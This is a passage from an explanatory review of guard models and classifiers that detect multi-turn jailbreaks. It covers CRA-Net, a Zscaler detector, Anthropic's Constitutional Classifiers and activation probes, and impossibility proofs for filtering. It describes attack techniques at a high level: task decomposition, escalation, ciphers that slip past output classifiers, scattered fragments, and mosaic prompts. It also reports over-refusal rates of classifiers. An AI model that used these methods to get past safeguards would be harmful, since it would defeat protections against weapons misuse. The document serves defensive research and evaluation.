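The researchers then trained a small network, CRA-Net, on the three signals and a few other numbers, such as the length of each reply and an ordinary filter's score for the turn. It has about 52,000 parameters and never receives the text. It learns how the signals change over a conversation instead of adding them with fixed weights. Its AUROC on test conversations of the same kind was 0.993.

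### Templates and conversation length

Much of that result came from how the researchers made the test. A program had assembled the conversations from 75 templates, so the training and test conversations shared many sentences. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write eight paraphrases of each template and repeated the experiment, including the training. CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829. On divided tasks alone, it fell from 0.959 to 0.417, which is worse than random guessing.

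They also left one type of attack at a time out of the training data, using the original templates. CRA-Net still had a perfect AUROC when the omitted type was conversations in which the user wears down the assistant's refusals, but only 0.447 when it was divided tasks. Wearing down refusals is a form of escalation, and the refusals become rarer whatever the topic. A divided task may never provoke a refusal, so the network had no familiar pattern to detect.

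More varied training data helped only partly. When the data included paraphrased templates and four types of attack instead of two, the average AUROC on the type left out of training rose from 0.384 to 0.628, but the AUROC on divided tasks was still only 0.339.

Filters for single prompts also do worse on prompts from collections they weren't trained on. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that run on ordinary processors and mostly look at which words and letter sequences a prompt contains. They pooled 43,523 harmful and harmless prompts from nine public collections. When they divided the pool at random into training and test sets, a classifier called LightGBM caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks, with an F1 of 0.968. When they trained it on four collections and tested it on the other five, it caught 26.0%, with an F1 of 0.412.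 A filter that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.985 on the second test, because 97% of the prompts were harmful.

A random split puts prompts from the same source, often built on the same template, in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well by recognising patterns typical of that source. An operator who trusted the 0.968 score would also get little warning of the problem, because the classifier confidently labelled 72% of the attacks in the second test harmless. A system that sends only doubtful prompts to a stronger model would have let all of these through.

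Conversation length can distort a test even more. CoSafe, a public collection from 2024, is one source of attacks for testing conversation-level detectors. In the version that Mishra and colleagues examined, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns is enough to separate the groups perfectly. The comparison group also includes many direct attacks, so it isn't harmless. After the researchers used this data to set the threshold for their weighted sum, the method flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn chats they tested.

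### A test on human-written attacks

The researchers combined the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe, which they describe as human-written, with 222 harmless chats. All the conversations had three user turns, to remove the effect of length. CRA-Net had trained only on the generated conversations. Two small guard models received the full transcripts and had no extra training.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
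| Weighted sum of the signals | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 |

The weighted sum nearly always ranked harmless chats as more suspicious than attacks, mainly because harmless chats change topic more. Llama Guard 3 had reached 0.996 on the generated conversations, so testing on those alone would not have revealed its weakness.

CRA-Net learned something that transfers to conversations written by people, but an operator needs a threshold for flagging conversations as well as a good ranking of them. With the threshold chosen on the generated data, the network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. With a new threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, it flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats.

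The thresholds are also fragile. For a later version of CRA-Net, the paper reports that a threshold of 0.476 flagged every harmless chat in a larger sample, while 0.492 flagged none. It also reports that the higher threshold increased the share of harmful test conversations caught from 90% to 100%, which can't be right because raising a threshold can never catch more. If the false-positive figures are correct, the harmless chats all scored within 0.016 of one another, and a slight change in how people write could make the detector flag nearly everyone.

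Qwen3Guard's figures have a similar problem. The paper lists an AUROC of 0.997 and a false-positive rate of 100% at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. With that AUROC, the false-positive rate at that threshold could be at most 3%, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

The AUROC may be the correct figure, but it probably overstates how well the guard detects attacks. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a detector could partly tell them apart by style. CoSafe was also public before Qwen3Guard came out, so some of its text may have been in the guard's training data.

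### Why Qwen3Guard did well on one test and badly on the other

The same version of Qwen3Guard that ranked these conversations almost perfectly flagged only 17% of the full task sequences in AgentHazard. Some of the difference arises because the studies used different measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas Feng and colleagues counted "unsafe" verdicts. A guard that scores every harmful task slightly above every harmless one has a perfect AUROC, even if it calls nearly all the harmful tasks safe.

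The material probably matters more. In the CoSafe attacks, later messages refer back to earlier ones with words such as "it" or "them". A guard that reads the whole transcript can work out what "it" means, and the harmful subject is then stated plainly, much as in the chats that guard models train on. The transcript also contains the assistant's replies, which may themselves be harmful.

An AgentHazard task may never state its harmful purpose, so the guard has to use file names, settings and commands to work out what the finished program would do. A record of the agent's actions might have made the purpose clearer, but the guards didn't receive one.

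Llama Guard 3 flagged more of the divided tasks than Qwen3Guard but did far worse on the chats. The studies used different sizes of Llama Guard 3, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a good result on conversations is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle an agent's work.

### A detector that reads every turn

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built at the security company Zscaler. It works from the text of the conversation and needs no hand-designed signals.

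The design avoids much of the computation that long texts usually require. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and needs nearly 38 million comparisons per layer. The Zscaler detector first processes each turn separately and condenses it into a list of 768 numbers. This takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer for all 24 turns. A second, smaller network then processes these summaries together and can also access individual words in any turn.

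The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. They tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler detector, turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
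| Zscaler detector, complete | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The complete detector had an F1 of 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7. In the fourth row, the researchers replaced the second network with an average of the turn summaries, which ignores the order of the turns. This version still caught three quarters of the attacks, which means much of the test doesn't depend on how one turn leads to another. The additional 16.5 percentage points from the second network are better evidence that modeling the conversation as a whole helps.

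These are a vendor's results for its own detector. The harmless test conversations come largely from the same public collections as the training data. The researchers removed duplicates, including conversations with the same first or last user message, but the detector, unlike the general models, had still been trained on similar chats. Its lead over those models would probably shrink on traffic from a customer's own service.

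If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about 3% of the detector's flags would be correct, even with a false-positive rate of 2.8%.

The headline figure also reflects escalation and disguise more than decomposition. Half of the 48,339 attacks in the training data present a harmful request as research, journalism or fiction, while only 2,095, or about 4%, divide a task into harmless questions.

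In an analysis of 1,000 conversations, the second network gave more weight to late user turns in attacks than in harmless chats, up to 16 times as much at turn 21. Hu and colleagues conclude that it has learned to look for escalation. The pattern could also arise if the attacks in the sample were longer than the harmless chats, since a short chat has no turn 21. Comparing conversations of equal length would help settle this, as it did for CoSafe.

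### What it costs to keep the history

Like the detector for picture stories, a detector that rereads the whole chat at every turn does more work as the chat grows. In a 20-turn chat, it reads 210 turns in total, counting repeats.

The signals that Mishra and colleagues use take longer to compute as a conversation grows, because the program works through the whole history each time. Computing them for one new turn took 73 milliseconds in a conversation of 8 user turns, 407 milliseconds at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128. The researchers recommend CRA-Net for its speed. The network needs only 0.2 milliseconds for eight turns, but it can't run without the signals, so the complete detector is hardly faster than Llama Guard 3 1B, which processed an eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

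The Zscaler detector processes each turn separately, so a service could save computation by storing the results for old turns and processing only the new one. The detector reads only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, although the longest test conversation had 102 turns. If the first steps of a divided task came before those 24 turns, the detector can't connect them to the last ones.

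A general model can read the whole transcript without special training. GPT-4o mini separated the generated conversations perfectly, for about $0.0003 each, or $300 per million. Majhi and colleagues estimate that checking a million prompts costs 17 cents with their cheapest classifier and $13.54 with a guard built on a 2-billion-parameter model.

Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o mini too slow and too expensive for this job. It seems affordable for a company that already pays to generate every reply, even if repeated checks would multiply the price. The delay of one to three seconds is a bigger problem for a chat assistant, and so is having to send private conversations to another company.

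How much privacy users lose depends on what the detector stores. A running score requires only one number per conversation, while a detector that combines the steps needs the text or a detailed record of it. The signal that counts revealed facts, for example, keeps an entry for each named person, with details such as employer, location and schedule. The detector therefore has to build the same profile as the user it is meant to detect, and anyone who broke into its records could read that profile.

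The researchers suggest keeping only the most sensitive entries and letting old ones fade. This limits the damage from a leak and reduces the memory the detector needs, but it weakens detection. If a name came up at turn 5 and again at turn 45, a detector with a short memory would treat the second mention as the first.

An operator also has to decide whether to keep any information from a conversation after it ends. If the detector starts afresh each time, a user can evade it by splitting a harmful task across conversations. Linking conversations by account would close that gap, but it would require long-term records on every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, and would still miss a task split across several accounts or models.

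### Asking about the purpose

A flag on a whole conversation is often hard to justify to the user, because each message may be harmless on its own. Ending the conversation at once is therefore harsh, especially when most flags are wrong. Mishra and colleagues recommend first warning the user and asking what they are trying to do. If the score stays high, the operator can require confirmation or a new login, or switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk persists. They did not test how well this works.

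Many people who trigger such a detector will have no bad intent. The researchers give the example of a student who asks for a hint, then a more specific one, and eventually has the full solution to an assignment. Blocking the student would teach them nothing, but the assistant could ask to see their own attempt and help with the part that went wrong.

The user asking about his colleague might say that he is organising a surprise party, which would explain his interest in her working hours and her flatmate's plans. The assistant could suggest asking the flatmate which evening would suit, and offer to draft the message.

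A stalker could give the same answer, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as proof. But the stated purpose narrows down what help the user needs. Withholding the colleague's route home barely affects someone planning a party, but it denies a stalker the information he wanted. If the user keeps asking for the route, the request is much stronger evidence of a harmful purpose than it was before he mentioned the party.

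## Anthropic's classifiers for prompts and replies, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic protects several of its Claude models with filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas most of the guard models described so far cover many kinds of harm. The first version, from 2025, checks prompts and replies separately, while its successor, from January 2026, checks them together.

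The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues, who built the first version, define these as ways of prompting that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. A jailbreak that works on one question in three would be of little use to a person without scientific training, who would need many correct answers to make a weapon and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

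The researchers illustrate this with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with an answer half as detailed. Their most successful tester got full answers to six questions in ten. If the other four answers were half as detailed, the average chance per step would be 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps would fall from about 8% to about 1 in 470,000. But the calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts. The researchers acknowledge that someone who noticed a failed step and asked about it again would have a much better chance.

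### Training from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", which has one written list describing forbidden content and another describing permitted content. The classifiers should allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. The permitted list for chemical weapons also includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake identity card. The classifier learns to let these through, and Claude's refusal training has to deal with them.

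Anthropic then uses a version of Claude without refusal training to write the training examples, because the ordinary version would refuse to write many of them. The examples include prompts for every category on the lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals from the examples. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without asking people to label thousands of texts.

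The team then makes altered copies of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks or combining several changes. A model is also given descriptions of known attacks and used to generate new ones, including some that take several turns. The training data also includes harmless prompts, written by contractors, to limit false alarms.

The input classifier learns to block harmful requests and any attempt to agree on a code that the output classifier couldn't decode, as in the example of the shortbread recipe disguised as travel plans.

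The output classifier scores the reply at every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply when a score exceeds the threshold. Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, however, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

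p(t) = (1 − ω) × latest score + ω × highest score so far

The factor ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

A classifier can flag a reply correctly but too late. The researchers checked this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts by cutting off each flagged reply where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful text.

### Two months of attacks on a prototype

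Anthropic tested a prototype with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours testing the prototype, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000". The participants tried encodings, text in images, divided tasks, gradual escalation and role play.

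Each participant tried to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

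The marking was generous to the attackers. Many of the highest-scoring answers were long and general and gave little useful help. A fault in the software around the classifier made one report appear to pass all ten questions. The software had sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too high a rate for a commercial product. The test shows that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for two months, but it provides little evidence about whether a filter with a tolerable number of false alarms could do the same.

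The researchers also measured the effect of each layer on a tenth of the participants' prompts. A Claude model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because participants had often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful.

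### A version with fewer refusals

The team then trained a more practical pair of classifiers, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. These covered only chemical weapons, and their constitution had a much longer list of permitted content. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

Some of the prompts used disguises that were absent from the training data, which makes the result more convincing. But the researchers appear to have chosen the classifiers' thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks, and nobody adapted the prompts after seeing which ones failed.

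The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, an increase of 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The same method applied to the prototype's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the increase was small partly because the classifiers covered a narrower subject.

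The classifiers increased the computing needed for each exchange by an estimated 23.7%. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens, including the earlier conversation and attached text, and the average reply had about 600. Nearly all the extra computing therefore went into reading prompts.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. According to Anthropic's report, 339 participants passed at least one level. Together they spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats with the model.

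Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, found a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes between questions and, for the last question, a prompt containing parts of the answer. The other two participants used several different jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results and reports total prize money of $55,000.

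The most successful techniques included ciphers and encodings that got replies past the output classifier. Participants also used role play, prompt injection and harmless substitutes for suspicious words.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers on their attacks. But a real attacker would have more than a week and might share a working jailbreak with others instead of reporting it.

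Government testers had much better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which were given unprotected models, design documents and the classifiers' scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, including one that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic restructured the whole system in response, because patching that one jailbreak would not have stopped similar ones.

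### Two weaknesses of separate filters

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Both come from judging the prompt and the reply separately.

In the first, the attacker scatters fragments of the request through a long stretch of harmless material, and the model puts them together. The input classifier receives only the fragments and the harmless material. This resembles task decomposition, except that all the pieces arrive in one message and the model joins them.

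In the second, the model gives a reply that makes sense only when read with its prompt, like the shortbread itinerary. The input classifier's training against coded communication should help, but only if the classifier recognises that the prompt sets up a code. An attacker can combine the two weaknesses by scattering the instruction that sets up the code. Such disguises tend to make the model's answers worse, though Zhu and colleagues found one way past the deployed classifiers that reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

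### Judging the prompt and reply together

An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses. It reads the prompt first and then checks the reply in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in view. When the model reassembles a scattered request, the classifier can read the assembled text. If the reply is in code, the classifier can also read the message that defines the code. The system saves its computations for the prompt, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch.

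Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier worked well on exchanges if it continued from the prompt into the reply, so they did not train a new one.

The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their own version of the first-generation system in another bug bounty. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

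Based on these numbers, reading both sides appears to help, but the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a more capable model read the replies. The larger model also increased the compute needed to run the system by about 50%.

### A cascade of two classifiers

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier to screen all traffic. Only the larger classifier can block an exchange, so the smaller one's threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every known attack.

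The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the small one uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the large one adds an average of 0.10. The total is 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it from the small classifier.

The whole system needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated large classifier alone needed three times less.

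A cascade can still miss attacks that its large classifier would catch. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. The choice of first stage therefore matters as much as the choice of second. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, but its first stage checks only whether the text is about biology. This is easier to determine, though it sends all biology text, including harmless homework, to the second stage.

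### Reading the model's internal states

Even a small classifier has to process again all the text that the guarded model processes. An activation probe avoids this by using numbers the guarded model has already computed.

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, z(t). A positive score suggests a harmful exchange and a negative score a harmless one. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

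Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the researchers average them over the latest M tokens:

a(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

The probe averages token scores over a window of M = 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −1.25 and the probe doesn't raise an alarm. If all 16 score +2, the average is +2 and it does. Much shorter or longer windows gave worse results.

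In use, the system replaces this average with one that gives older scores gradually less weight, much like the running score for conversations described earlier. It then stores only one number per exchange instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why the training loss needs weights

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Ordinary training would apply the exchange's label to every token. If two exchanges began with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one later turned harmful, the probe would learn to predict a 50% chance of harm for the shared opening.

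Cunningham and colleagues correct this by giving the tokens different weights in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = sum of w(t) × error(t)

w(t) = exp(a(t) / τ) / sum of exp(a(u) / τ) over all tokens u

Here, error(t) measures how far the prediction at token t is from the label. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores get most of the weight, and the weights add up to one.

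In a hypothetical example, a probe gives three tokens averaged scores of −3, −3 and +3, which correspond to a 5%, 5% and 95% chance of harm. These scores are correct if the exchange turns harmful only at the third token, but the third score is a false alarm if the whole exchange is harmless.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from the third token | 2.05 | 0.06 |
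| Harmless throughout | 1.05 | 3.03 |

With equal weights, training would penalise the correct prediction about twice as heavily as the false alarm. The new weights penalise the false alarm about fifty times as heavily as the correct prediction. This suits a filter that stops a reply at the first high score, because a single false alarm would cut off a harmless answer. A probe that gave every token a low score would also be penalised. If all three tokens of the harmful exchange scored −3, the loss would be 3.05.

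### What the probe adds

The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people had tried to get help with weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, a lower rate than for the cascade's small classifier and nearly as low as for the large one. Removing either the averaging or the weights made the probe worse, as did using fewer layers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

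Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone. One could more often catch what the other missed because their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two external classifiers, which read the same text and learned from the same examples.

Anthropic argues in its announcement of the new system that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal states. That may be true, but the 7,000 recorded exchanges are not a test of it, because the people who wrote them were not attacking a probe.

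A stronger argument for probes is that they improve as the model they guard improves. Wu and Wei (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* on 20 open models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, including recognising harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

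With Cunningham and colleagues' design, the error fell steadily with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, it followed this rule, in which N is the number of parameters in billions:

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling in model size lowered the error by about 14%. In the other families, the reduction ranged from 7% to 24%. Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labeled examples. The probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its best result, while the probe on the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240.

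As the guarded model grows, the gap in capability between it and a small external filter widens. A probe benefits from the larger model's own processing of the text, so it comes closer to the "safety-capability parity" that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called for in 2023, in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect.

However, the rule describes only fixed examples, not attackers who adapt. Wu and Wei also used models that had not yet been trained as assistants. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, the error of 0.056 means that the probe ranks a random pair of true and false statements wrongly about once in 18 times. The paired statements differ in only a few words, which makes them harder to tell apart than most real traffic, but that error rate would still be far too high for a deployed filter.

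### Four systems compared

Anthropic's final system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

The table compares all four systems. Computing cost is relative to the first.

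| System | Model guarded | Computing cost | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

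Refusals fell by less than Anthropic suggests. The final system refused 0.05%, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the researchers' own version of the original system, but more than either of the two systems immediately before it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it takes the original system's refusal rate to be 0.38%. That figure was an increase of 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, measured with a different constitution.

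A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million queries. If 10 of those million queries were harmful, as in the invented example at the start, at least 98% of the refusals would be wrong. Most users would never see a wrong refusal, but people who work in chemistry or biology probably would, because the probe has a higher false-alarm rate on scientific questions.

There is much less evidence on robustness, because participants found very few high-risk vulnerabilities. If these discoveries are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so a range of compatible rates can be calculated from each count. The intervals below were calculated this way from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

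| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The final system has the lowest rate, but if it were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, participants would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, a result this favourable would occur about 15% of the time.

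The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that use them, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time. These calculations are also optimistic, because discoveries are rarely independent. A participant who finds one weakness may turn it into several attacks or tell others about it.

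The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-prepared and better-paid attackers would make those systems look weaker than they are. The guarded models changed too, and newer models may refuse more requests on their own. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change in models to matter little when comparing the first two systems, because earlier results showed that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

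They also point out that the final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be found sooner than a single attack, even if all of them are equally hard to find. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final system's 30.

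### Attacks outside the bounty programme

No participant found a jailbreak that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. The bounty had produced a similar result for the two-stage cascade, which the abstract in the ICLR conference programme presents as the production system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding is better evidence about determined attackers than the absence of a universal jailbreak among the bounty reports.

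In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack known to succeed against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Anthropic confirmed this. The paper recommended that companies also monitor for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

Such monitoring differs from the four classifier systems, which judge one exchange at a time and have no record of the same person's earlier attempts. Even the first generation withstood thousands of attempts for each serious failure, so an operator who counted blocked attempts by account could have noticed many of the attackers long before they succeeded. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, but a hundred on one account in an afternoon are much stronger evidence. A chemist working through a long set of questions might also collect several.

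## Proofs that some requests cannot be filtered

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounties found at least one serious vulnerability in each of the company's four classifier systems. Developers can fix such weaknesses one at a time, but two groups of researchers have published proofs that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be free of weaknesses.

### Filtering by meaning and by form

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filtering by form from filtering by meaning. A filter by form looks for a pattern, as a word list does. A filter by meaning has to recognise content whatever its wording, which most guard models try to do.

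One proof concerns output filters that judge meaning. It starts from the premise that a forbidden reply is still unacceptable when written in a code the user can decode, because the user ends up with the same information.

Suppose a filter on a model's replies blocks "Feed the cat" and allows "Water the roses". A user could tell the model to write each sentence in place of the other. "Water the roses" would then mean "Feed the cat", so the filter should block it too. A user could set up a similar rule for any permitted reply, and a filter that reads only the reply can't detect the rule. If the filter must never let a forbidden meaning through, it has to block every reply.

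The proof assumes that the model can apply any rewriting rule the user describes, that the user may know a rule the filter doesn't, and that the filter must block a reply whenever it could have a hidden meaning.

In 2023, models made too many mistakes to follow every rule, but Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a tool for running code would make them far more reliable. The assumption that the rule is secret is weaker when the filter also reads the prompt, as an exchange classifier does, because the user may have to explain the rule there. The researchers accept that this proof doesn't cover such filters, but note that two parties can use standard cryptography to agree on a secret key in messages that anyone may read. Each party must keep one number secret, however, which would be difficult for a model whose operator can read all its working.

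The proof's least realistic assumption is that a filter must be certain a text is harmless before allowing it. By the same reasoning, a prison censor could never approve a letter, since any sentence might be a prearranged code. Reading the letters still stops prisoners who have not arranged a code. The proof rules out a perfect filter, but it does not establish how often a good one would fail.

### Programs with unpredictable behaviour

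Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about computer programs, which models often write. A program could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and print an insult if it finds one. A filter would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program will ever print the insult. Running the program might not help, because a search that has found nothing after a year could still succeed later.

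In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter that judged every program by its behaviour would have to solve a problem of this kind, which computer scientists call undecidable.

Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite computer virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. However, a filter that fails on some programs can still judge most others correctly, and it can block programs it can't analyse.

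The argument also applies to some prompts. Instructions that tell a model how to encode its answer amount to a small program, and a filter may be unable to work out what they produce without following them. This makes it harder for an input filter to catch the secret codes that defeat an output filter.

### Harmless pieces from separate conversations

Even a filter that judged every reply correctly could let a user assemble something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues describe a form of task decomposition that they call "mosaic prompts", in which the user requests each permitted piece in a separate conversation and combines the pieces afterwards. Their main example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to restore them. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary programs.

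Guard models miss most divided tasks even when they receive all the steps. When each step is sent in a separate conversation, a detector that reads the whole conversation still receives only one. If the user opened several accounts, the operator would need payment records or network addresses to link them. The user could also send each step to a different company's model, and no company would then have enough evidence to recognise the task unless the companies shared records of their users' conversations.

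Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a plot by the novelist Isaac Asimov in which robots are forbidden to harm people, but several of them together poison someone by each performing a step that seems innocent.

The method assumes that the user knows how to divide the task and join the results. Every forbidden text consists of harmless letters, but a person who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text. For some tasks, the overall plan is the hard part. A user might get the plan from the model too, though a filter could more easily recognise a question about the plan. The assumption may not hold for software agents, because a tool that receives several harmless pieces might combine them for a user who doesn't know how.

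In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still obtain a forbidden text by asking about one bit at a time. A shortbread recipe of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. The model would also have to produce the same recipe each time, or the bits wouldn't fit together. An input filter might recognise the questions, and an operator who monitored accounts would probably notice someone asking thousands of them.

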